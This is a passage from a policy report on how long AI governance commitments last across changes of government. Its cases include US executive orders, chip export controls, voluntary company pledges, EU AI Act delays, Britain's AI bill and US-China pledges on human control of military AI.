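Here μ₀ is the vulnerability that exists without a standardised review, and η is how easily the successor can exploit the review. The successor can also break the rules openly, which succeeds with probability *F*₀. The total chance that the successor escapes democratic control is

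*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀)e^(−μ).

Standardising the review lowers *F*₀ because auditors notice open violations more easily, but it raises μ. Suppose that 80% of business goes through the review, μ₀ is 0 and η is 1. These numbers are invented:

| Standardisation of the review | Chance that open abuse succeeds | Total chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 20% | 46% |
| Full | 15% | 62% |

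The first reforms make the government safer because they prevent much open abuse. Later ones prevent little more, and their main effect is to show the successor what will pass review. Peterson would keep the records but also limit how many versions of a decision politicians can submit for review, separate the people who evaluate a decision from those who carry it out, and add quick ways to reverse harmful decisions. If these safeguards halved η, the chance of failure under full standardisation would fall from 62% to 43%.

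Peterson's paper is theoretical and does not test its model on American policy. It also concerns a successor who hides bad intentions, whereas Trump's budget office openly said it wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. But government purchasing shows a milder version of the mechanism. Biden's memo of October 2024 set conditions for buying AI, mainly to manage its risks. Trump's budget office replaced it and later added a memo requiring "unbiased AI". Officials who had learned to question suppliers about safety could use much the same procedure to question them about politics.

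The testing institute has moved away from one of Peterson's safeguards. If its staff report to the White House, the people who evaluate AI models are closer to those who decide AI policy, even if the tests have not changed.

### Legal form or shared goals

Policies with a stronger legal basis did not always last longer. In principle, a statute should outlast an executive order, and an executive order should outlast a pledge with no legal force. The one AI statute in the table has survived, but so have two executive orders from Trump's first term. Biden's 2023 order had the same legal form but did not survive, and the company pledges and the testing institute outlasted it despite their weaker legal foundations.

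Each instrument's requirements explain the results better. Of the ten instruments that a later president inherited, only Biden's 2023 order required AI developers to report to the government even if they did no business with it. That requirement ended completely. Research, technical standards, voluntary testing and land for data centres continued in some form. This fits the view that interests determine what lasts, but the evidence is a single burdensome requirement, which Trump had also promised voters he would remove.

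The survival of the National AI Initiative Act is weak evidence for the strength of statutes in general, because its provisions had so much support that they would probably have survived in a weaker legal form too. The Act funds research and coordinates agencies, which both parties wanted. Congress passed it as part of the annual defence bill, which Trump vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI. The House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13.

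When the parties or their members disagree about AI, Congress tends not to legislate. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, although Republicans controlled both houses. Negotiators later left a similar measure out of the defence bill. Trump then pursued the same goal through an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A later president could abolish the task force without Congress. Executive orders therefore deal with more disputed questions than statutes do, which partly explains why they don't last as long.

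Statutes can also lose much of their force without being amended. Jones Walker describes a federal retreat from disparate-impact cases, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. An AI system that screens job applicants could have this effect without anyone intending it. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, then with only two members, announced that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact cases. The main laws against discrimination at work have not changed, and workers and states can still bring claims against employers.

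A burdensome rule may also fail to last even when it is set by statute. In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law, which would have required risk assessments for AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The state later repealed and replaced it. The United States has never had a federal law that put real burdens on AI developers, so researchers cannot observe whether one would survive a president who opposed it. Without such a case, they cannot separate the effect of legal form from the effect of agreement between the parties.

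### Company pledges under two presidents

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary promises to the Biden administration. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised internal and external safety testing, better protection against cyberattacks and insiders, and more sharing of information with governments and researchers. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House (2023), and Apple became the 16th in July 2024.

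These were promises by companies, so a change of president did not release anyone from them, but it did change whether the government would check that they were kept. In late 2024, for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would continue. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce gave general statements about responsible AI or working with the new administration. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and the article includes no reply from the other seven.

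The pledges were easy to keep. FedScoop noted that many covered work the companies were likely to do anyway, and one policy expert it interviewed said the pledges were not "game-changing". Companies had made progress on safety testing and cybersecurity, which served their own interests, but less on public reporting. The pledges' survival is therefore weak evidence that such promises can bind.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the same weakness. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces much of the text, which Trump signed with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company is to

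- monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, and make sure that they do not hack other systems,
- have an internal team check that these controls work,
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them as well, and
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

The accord calls for more definite measures than the 2023 pledges did, particularly an outside auditor and a board committee. A journalist could ask each company for its auditor's name. But the accord names no common auditor or standard way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so two companies could both comply while holding themselves to very different standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration has not said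 how it will monitor compliance.

All four duties fall on the companies, so the next president will have little to uphold or revoke. If that president ignores the accord, the companies could continue their audits or quietly stop. The audits are most likely to last if customers, insurers or investors come to expect them. The signatories accepted that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." This does not oblige anyone to support a bill, but members of Congress can quote it to a company that opposes one.

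Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, will also advise on what the government should do. It has 120 days to report. If the period began with Trump's announcement on 4 October 2026, the report is due at the start of February 2027, about a month after the new Congress convenes.

### What the new Congress can lock in

Democrats will control both houses from 3 January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) gives them 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few results outstanding. Even with these large majorities, they cannot make AI law alone.

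Senate opponents can filibuster most bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so Democrats, with 55 seats, would need five Republicans. A majority could abolish the filibuster, but Murray and Miranda report in *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises* that the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer avoided the question the day after the election. The larger obstacle is Trump's veto, which would remain even without the filibuster. An override takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. Trump told reporters that he would probably get along with the Democrats, but added, "I have the power of the veto," according to The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*.

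The same hurdles would protect a law once it passed. If Congress passed a testing requirement in 2027 with Trump's signature, repealing it would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. If Democrats abolished the filibuster to pass AI rules, Republicans could repeal them just as easily if they later held the Senate, the House and the presidency.

Spending bills give Democrats more leverage, because the president also needs those bills to pass. Jones Walker notes that Congress could fund technical staff at NIST and the testing institute, refuse money for lawsuits against state AI laws, or make funding depend on tests and reports. Doubling the institute's budget would cost only $10 million a year. But most spending provisions last a single year, so they have to be renegotiated every year. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December 2026, before the new majority took office.

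Congress has some powers that do not need the president's consent. Committees can demand documents and question officials, and WilmerHale expects them to ask what the institute now tests and how changes of leadership have affected its independence. A committee that obtained the unpublished reports could restore some of the institute's lost openness. The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees to bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, but neither oversight nor confirmation can create a lasting duty for AI companies.

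Democrats can also protect state AI laws by declining to override them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the committee that handles most AI bills, has opposed a comprehensive federal law that would displace state laws. California requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, will sit in the new House. These state laws stay in force whoever is president unless Congress or the courts set them aside, so they may prove to be the most durable American rules on AI safety.

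Narrow technical bills have the best chance of becoming federal law. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the outgoing Congress, would direct NIST to develop standards for identifying, tracking and controlling AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The standards would be voluntary for developers, so a later administration would have little reason to seek the law's repeal.

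Congress could also establish the testing institute in law. Cantwell sponsored a bill to do so in 2024, and a Senate committee approved it, but it never became law. A statute that guaranteed only the institute's existence would achieve little, since it has stayed open without one. To protect the testing, Congress would have to specify what the institute must test, require it to publish the results and keep paying for enough staff to do the work.

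## Whether a change of government is what breaks AI commitments

Changes of government seem to break some AI commitments. Trump, for example, ended the reporting duty in Biden's 2023 AI order on the day he took office. But governments also keep some AI policies they inherit and drop some of their own, so a rival country that watched only for elections could miss much of the risk.

### American limits on chip sales

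In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on processing speed and on how fast they exchange data with other chips. The limits covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training AI. Nvidia designed versions with slower connections that fell just below the limits, and a year later the administration changed the rules to cover them. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's computing power by the official measure.

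The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 went much further. Biden's administration published it days before leaving office. It let companies sell chips freely to 18 close allies, kept the tight limits on China and other countries under arms embargoes, and capped how much computing power most other countries could buy. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, Trump's Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule.

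After taking office, Trump dropped the diffusion rule but kept the limits on China, both of which he had inherited from his predecessor. The diffusion rule restricted Nvidia's sales in more than 100 countries, including Gulf states with which Trump was negotiating large chip deals the week he dropped it. The rule was also too new to have gained defenders.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the department formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, 18 months after its withdrawal. A count of repeals would therefore date the rule's end too late. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the department's admission that the rule "has never been enforced".

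Trump then changed direction twice without any further change of president.

| Date | Decision | China's access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | Tighter |
| July 2025 | The administration agrees to grant those licences | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Officials may approve sales of the more powerful H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Data centres abroad need licences to serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Tighter |

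The effective ban on the H20 lasted about three months and led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge. Trump lifted the ban as part of the trade deal over rare earths. He also agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, which Biden's rules had barred, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's computing power.

The rule of 16 November 2026 closed a different gap, which had let Chinese companies rent the use of advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia without bringing them into China. Under the new rule, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA gives the limit as roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips. The National Law Review explains that the rule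 can also cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such a customer.

Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, unless the buyer is an American company that meets monthly reporting requirements. All five countries had faced caps under Biden's diffusion rule, so the administration that abandoned that worldwide system has rebuilt a small part of it.

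No election explains the timing of the US rule tightening restrictions on China's access to AI chips. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a Commerce Department trying to look tough after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports divisions within the administration, including a challenge by the treasury secretary to the commerce secretary earlier that month. According to The Vanguard USA, Commerce said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule. A country can act as if it had a new government when different officials gain influence over the same president. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump met Xi Jinping three days after the rule was issued and agreed on "minimum guardrails"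 for AI.

The legal form of these controls made the changes easier. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that Commerce used a 2018 law on export controls to adopt the November rule without the usual advance notice and public comment, and took comments only after the rule was in force. Although export controls are agency rules, a president can change them almost as quickly as an executive order.

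The H20 ban is the clearest case of a reversal without a change of government, because Trump both imposed and lifted it. The H200 decision is harder to classify because Trump loosened a limit he had inherited, but only after keeping it for almost a year.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, with another year for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a delay. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

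Only some of the decision-makers had changed by the time the Commission proposed the delay. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both then and when it proposed the Act in 2021. But Europeans had elected a more right-wing Parliament in June 2024, after the old one approved the Act, and several national governments had changed, including Germany's.

Another reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed to show that they complied. Businesses had also complained about the cost, and many were European firms with influence over their own governments. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which fall mainly on a small number of mostly American companies, started on time in August 2025. This difference fits the interests view, though the missing standards would have caused trouble under any government.

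Postponement is a milder failure than repeal because the high-risk duties remain in law. But a second delay would be easier to justify than the first, and companies that prepared early for the 2026 deadline have learned that waiting can be cheaper.

### Britain after July 2024

Britain's general election in July 2024 replaced a Conservative government with a Labour one under Keir Starmer. Labour inherited an institute for testing AI models and a plan for a supercomputer, and had promised its own law on the most powerful models.

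The Conservatives set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Labour kept it and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". The release also announced a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, so the institute's scope did change somewhat, but its main task was still to test advanced models for serious risks.

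The institute's position has strengthened since then. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) report in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that the institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. They also describe an industry of more than 12,500 people that has grown up around the institute to check AI systems. That industry could defend the institute against a hostile government, although many of its workers may have little stake in tests of the most advanced models.

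Developers still give the institute access voluntarily. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of legal powers to obtain access among the gaps in British policy. The institute's survival therefore shows that a successor government will keep a body that costs public money but places no duty on companies.

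The supercomputer fared worse. In August 2024 Labour shelved £1.3 billion of Conservative promises, including £800 million for the supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for it. Labour said the Conservatives had never budgeted the money. The Conservatives replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. Kyle later told a parliamentary committee that the project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024).

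Ten months after the cancellation, the government promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer at the same university. *UK Government U-turn on Edinburgh supercomputer project* (Villegas, 2025) called the decision a major U-turn. The change of government may explain why the first promise failed, but it cannot explain the revival, because Labour was in power and Kyle was in charge of technology at both the cancellation and the revival. The original promise was also weak because it had no budget behind it.

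### A promise that its makers did not keep

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, traces what happened to that promise. The 2024 King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for new laws, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The May 2026 speech did not mention an AI bill. Starmer was prime minister for both speeches.

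The same manifesto sentence promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. In 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create such images of adults without their consent. The same party had made both promises to the same voters, but the ban burdened people whom no organised group wanted to defend, while the AI bill would have burdened some of the world's richest companies, which the government also wanted as partners. A ban on one kind of image was also much easier to draft than rules for the most advanced AI.

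Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, but Labour stayed in power. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) had expected any new leader to face pressure to carry out the manifesto. By September, however, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no movement on the promised bill.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop the most advanced language models in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought this overstated the law. Developers who train on material without permission risk a lawsuit from its owners, but they can legally train a model on material they own or have licensed.

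Events then changed the government's approach to AI more than the new leader had. AI agents had broken into computer systems in several countries, and in November a cyberattack that used AI tools disrupted the British department that pays welfare benefits. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the Financial Times' view that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham in July. By the end of November he had promised to take personal charge of the problem and had set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called for international agreement that humans must keep control of AI systems.

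This did not revive the manifesto promise. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want agreement abroad before they introduce a dedicated law at home. The government may still gain some of the promised powers through an addition to a cybersecurity bill, which it proposed in October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the addition would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it and ministers use it, Labour will have kept much of its promise.

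Public statements from that autumn are a poor guide to whether they will. Narayan also said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." A policy specialist at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the measures Narayan announced set no timetable and placed no duty on developers.

### Two bills in a winter of crisis

South Korea and Canada each had a major AI bill before parliament as their governments collapsed in the winter of 2024–25, but only South Korea's became law.

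President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him eleven days later. On 26 December the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously. An acting president's government completed the Act's passage into law in January 2025. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April, and Lee Jae-myung, from the opposing party, won the presidency in June. The Act took effect on schedule in January 2026.

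This change of government was about as severe as a democracy can go through, but it tested the Act only mildly. Lee inherited a law that his own party had voted for when it held a majority in the Assembly. The Act supports the AI industry as well as regulating it. Its maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) would not worry a large developer, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

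Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. Critics complained that it left the meaning of "high-impact" and many other details for later. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and suspended Parliament. Under Canadian procedure, the suspension ended every government bill that had not passed.

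Turnover only partly explains the bill's failure. The bill had already spent two and a half years in Parliament, and it died when Trudeau, still in office, ended the session. Mark Carney, also a Liberal, succeeded him in March and won an election in April. Carney's government could have reintroduced the bill, but his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. Canada's AI safety institute, which Trudeau's government had opened two months before his resignation, stayed open.

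If Canada's bill had passed in 2024, Carney's government would have needed a new law to repeal it. Because the bill had not passed, the government could abandon the policy by doing nothing. A crisis is therefore a greater threat to a promised law than to an existing one, even if the next leader comes from the same party.

### China under one leader

Xi Jinping has led China since 2012. In 2017 his government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with intermediate goals for 2020 and 2025. It still pursues that aim, and in 2025 it added the "AI Plus" programme, which promotes the use of AI across the economy.

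China's nine years of steady policy do not show that it would be a more dependable partner than the United States. The plan commits the government to pursue something that Xi wants, so its survival is no evidence that he would honour a promise to hold back. Downs and colleagues would call the plan a shallow commitment.

Xi's government has also dropped policies without a change of leader. Its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft of a general AI law, but the plan for 2025 did not. In October 2022 Xi defended China's strict "zero-Covid" controls at a Communist Party congress, and less than two months later the government abandoned most of them.

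Xi's record on military restraint is not reassuring either. In 2015 he stood beside Obama and said that China did not intend to militarise the disputed Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By the end of 2016, satellite pictures showed anti-aircraft weapons there. Chinese officials called the weapons defensive and denied that this was militarisation. China has also promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Every later leader has repeated that pledge, but no war has tested it.

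Long tenure can still make cooperation easier, because Xi may stay in office long enough to benefit from an agreement's later gains. But he would turn 87 in 2040, when the pause in Plan A would end, so the pause would probably have to survive a Chinese succession as well as American elections. If China behaves like the non-democracies in the alliance study by Leeds and colleagues, a successor who relied on different supporters would sharply raise the risk of China breaking the agreement.

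### What so few cases can show

The table sorts the main cases by whether the government changed and whether the commitment lasted.

| | Kept | Dropped, delayed or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Government changed | US limits on chips for China in January 2025; British testing institute; South Korea's AI Basic Act | US diffusion rule; Biden's reporting duty; Edinburgh supercomputer (later revived); Canada's AI and Data Act |
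| Government did not change | China's 2017 AI plan; EU duties on general-purpose models | US ban on H20 sales; US limit on H200 sales; EU high-risk duties; Labour's AI bill; China's general AI law |

Four of the seven commitments that went through a change of government failed, compared with five of the seven that did not go through one. On these figures, turnover appears to have made no difference. Reclassifying the H200 decision as a successor's reversal changes the figures to five of eight and four of six. With seven cases in each group, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the split were about as uneven as six failures against one.

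The comparison also ignores how long each period lasts. A new government can drop inherited commitments in its first few months, while a settled one has years in which to break a promise. Suppose the risk is 20% in the year of a changeover and 5% in each of the next three years. More than a third of all failures would then happen in those three years, even though a changeover quadrupled the risk. Reversals without turnover therefore prove that commitments can fail without it, but not that turnover is harmless.

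Reversals also attract more attention than continuity, so well-known cases probably exaggerate how often commitments fail. In addition, the same problem can cause both a leader to leave office and a policy to fail. Trudeau's government was unpopular and lacked a majority, which made it hard for the government to pass a bill and for him to stay in office.

Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. After Britain's 2024 election, one inherited commitment survived and another was lost, so the election alone cannot explain either result. The difference in what they required explains more. Across all the countries, governments mostly kept research plans, testing bodies and laws with small penalties. Costly duties on AI companies fared worse, whether or not the government changed. The EU's duties for general-purpose models are the main exception.

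Labour's AI bill best distinguishes the three views because their predictions about it differ. If the main danger to a promise is a successor, the bill should have been safe while Starmer was in office. If fear of the voters makes governments keep their promises, a written manifesto promise should have been among the hardest to drop. The interests view predicts that a costly duty with no organised beneficiary would fade under the government that promised it, and the bill did fade for two years. People who trust accountable governments can fairly reply that voters have not yet had a chance to respond at a general election, because the next one need not take place until August 2029.

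A better test would come if Parliament gave ministers the power to test AI models and a party that had campaigned against the power then won an election. A British government with a majority can repeal most laws, so legal obstacles would matter little. If the new government repealed the power even though most voters supported it, that would be evidence against the view that accountability to voters protects commitments. If it kept and used the power although developers opposed it and no organised group defended it, that would be evidence against the view that commitments depend on organised interests. If it did so because it feared the voters, that would also be evidence against the belief that governments cannot bind their successors.

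## What became of AI pledges between governments

On 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the presidential election, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden had 65 days left in office, so Xi made the pledge knowing that Trump would soon replace Biden.

At their 2024 meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called this the first such statement by the two countries. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the two governments' readouts side by side, and their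 wording on nuclear weapons is almost identical. The Chinese readout leaves out a line about developing military AI prudently, but the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) includes it.

The pledge required little of the United States, because Biden's 2022 nuclear strategy had already committed it to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Lima text did not address whether an AI system could tell a president that an attack was under way or recommend a response, and it provided for no inspections. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) reported for Reuters in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that it was unclear whether anything further would follow.

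Congress put a related policy into law a month later. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The law covers how officers carry out the president's decision, while the Lima pledge covers the decision itself, although Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described the law as the policy that Biden and Xi had agreed on. A president who let an AI system decide whether to launch, and then passed the order to human officers, would break the pledge but arguably not the law.

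The law does not depend on who is president, but it is a statement of policy and sets no penalty. Trump has not publicly renounced the Lima pledge, and keeping it has required no sacrifice from him.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told the television channel CNBC that the two had reached an agreement on AI and military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

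- humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes,
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions",
- nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

Suppose a general orders an offensive and autonomous drones then choose every target. The general has kept to the last version, because a human launched the operation, but has broken the first.

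No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is also more general. Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the article does not mention military decisions. China could deny promising anything about drones or missiles without contradicting its own record.

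| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | All military decisions, or only major ones |
| Role of humans | Control over the decision | Involvement |
| Form | Matching written accounts from both governments | Bessent's remarks in an interview |
| China's public position | Confirmed the pledge | Called for human control of AI in general |
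| Verification | None | None |

The Shenzhen agreement covers more decisions, since major military actions include nuclear strikes, but it requires less of the humans. An officer with thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations.

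Neither government presented the Shenzhen agreement as an update of the Lima pledge, so it makes most sense to treat them as separate promises. If the newer one had replaced the older, the two countries would have given up a clear written promise about nuclear weapons for a broader but vague oral one. The president who takes office in January 2029 will have a written text of the Lima pledge, but only a former treasury secretary's television interview as a record of the Shenzhen agreement, unless the two governments write it down first. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

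Trump's interest in human control is not evidence that Biden's promise bound him. Both presidents had reason to fear a machine starting a war by mistake, and Trump might have sought the same agreement even without the Lima meeting.

### Two beginnings for the same talks

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans came from the White House and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and the meeting produced no joint statement. The talks had already stalled when Biden left office eight months later, as the two governments had not held a second round.

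The United States and China resumed talks on AI in 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments during Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Officials met in September, 28 months after the Geneva meeting. China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article from the Taiwanese news group UDN. The ministry's description is consistent with the earlier meeting in Geneva, because the governments built a new forum under different ministries instead of reviving the old one.

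The new arrangement ties the AI talks to trade. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* gives 10 January 2027 as the end of the current trade truce. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks could easily stop too, even with both presidents still in office.

Xi visited Washington a few days after the September talks, and the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also gave November. The two governments' accounts already differed on a small point of terminology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports the White House's claim that both leaders had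 agreed to say "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry continued to write "AI".

Whether the November exchange took place depends partly on what counts as an exchange. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November on what the talks should cover next, still described the round as due that month. Both accounts predate the 27th, so they show that the governments had planned a meeting but not that they held it. The Korea Times wrote that the White House had probably meant the Shenzhen summit. If so, the two governments kept their promise on 19 November, when their leaders discussed AI.

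### The incident channel

Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. In November, Bessent was still saying that the two governments were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

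It could be useful in a case like the one the researcher Christopher LaRoche describes in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, the first country's government would need a quick way to show that it had not ordered an attack.

To do that, the government would first have to know what had happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then a shared threshold for telling the other side. The United States has no such federal rule. The reporting duty that Trump ended in 2025 covered safety tests, not incidents, but it gave the government a legal way to get information from developers. A president who wanted the channel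 to work would now have to rely on state laws and on what companies choose to disclose.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the arrangement cannot rest on oral promises. It calls for rules on which incidents countries must report, how quickly and in what detail, and on what happens to a country that fails to report. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the same account that his state could act first if Washington was slow. California already requires some developers to report serious incidents, but a state government cannot speak for American armed forces or intelligence agencies in a crisis.

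A working channel would have a good chance of surviving a change of president. It would cost little to run, and a hawkish government would have as much reason as a friendly one to avoid an accidental war. The greater danger is that one side will stop answering. China suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. The two countries restored high-level military contacts only after Biden and Xi, who had both been in office throughout, met in November 2023.

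### Declarations before and after January 2025

Most other AI pledges between governments are political declarations. The table records what the United States has done about the main ones.

| Pledge | Position under Biden | Position under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | Signed | Not renounced, largely ignored |
| Seoul Declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI, May 2024 | Signed | Not renounced, technical cooperation continues |
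| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, February 2025 | – | Refused to sign |
| New Delhi declaration on the impact of AI, February 2026 | – | Endorsed |
| US-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | Launched and promoted it | Not renounced, little sign of promotion |
| Summits on responsible military AI | Endorsed the 2024 document | Refused to endorse the 2026 one |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, September 2024 | Signed, not ratified | Neither ratified nor renounced |

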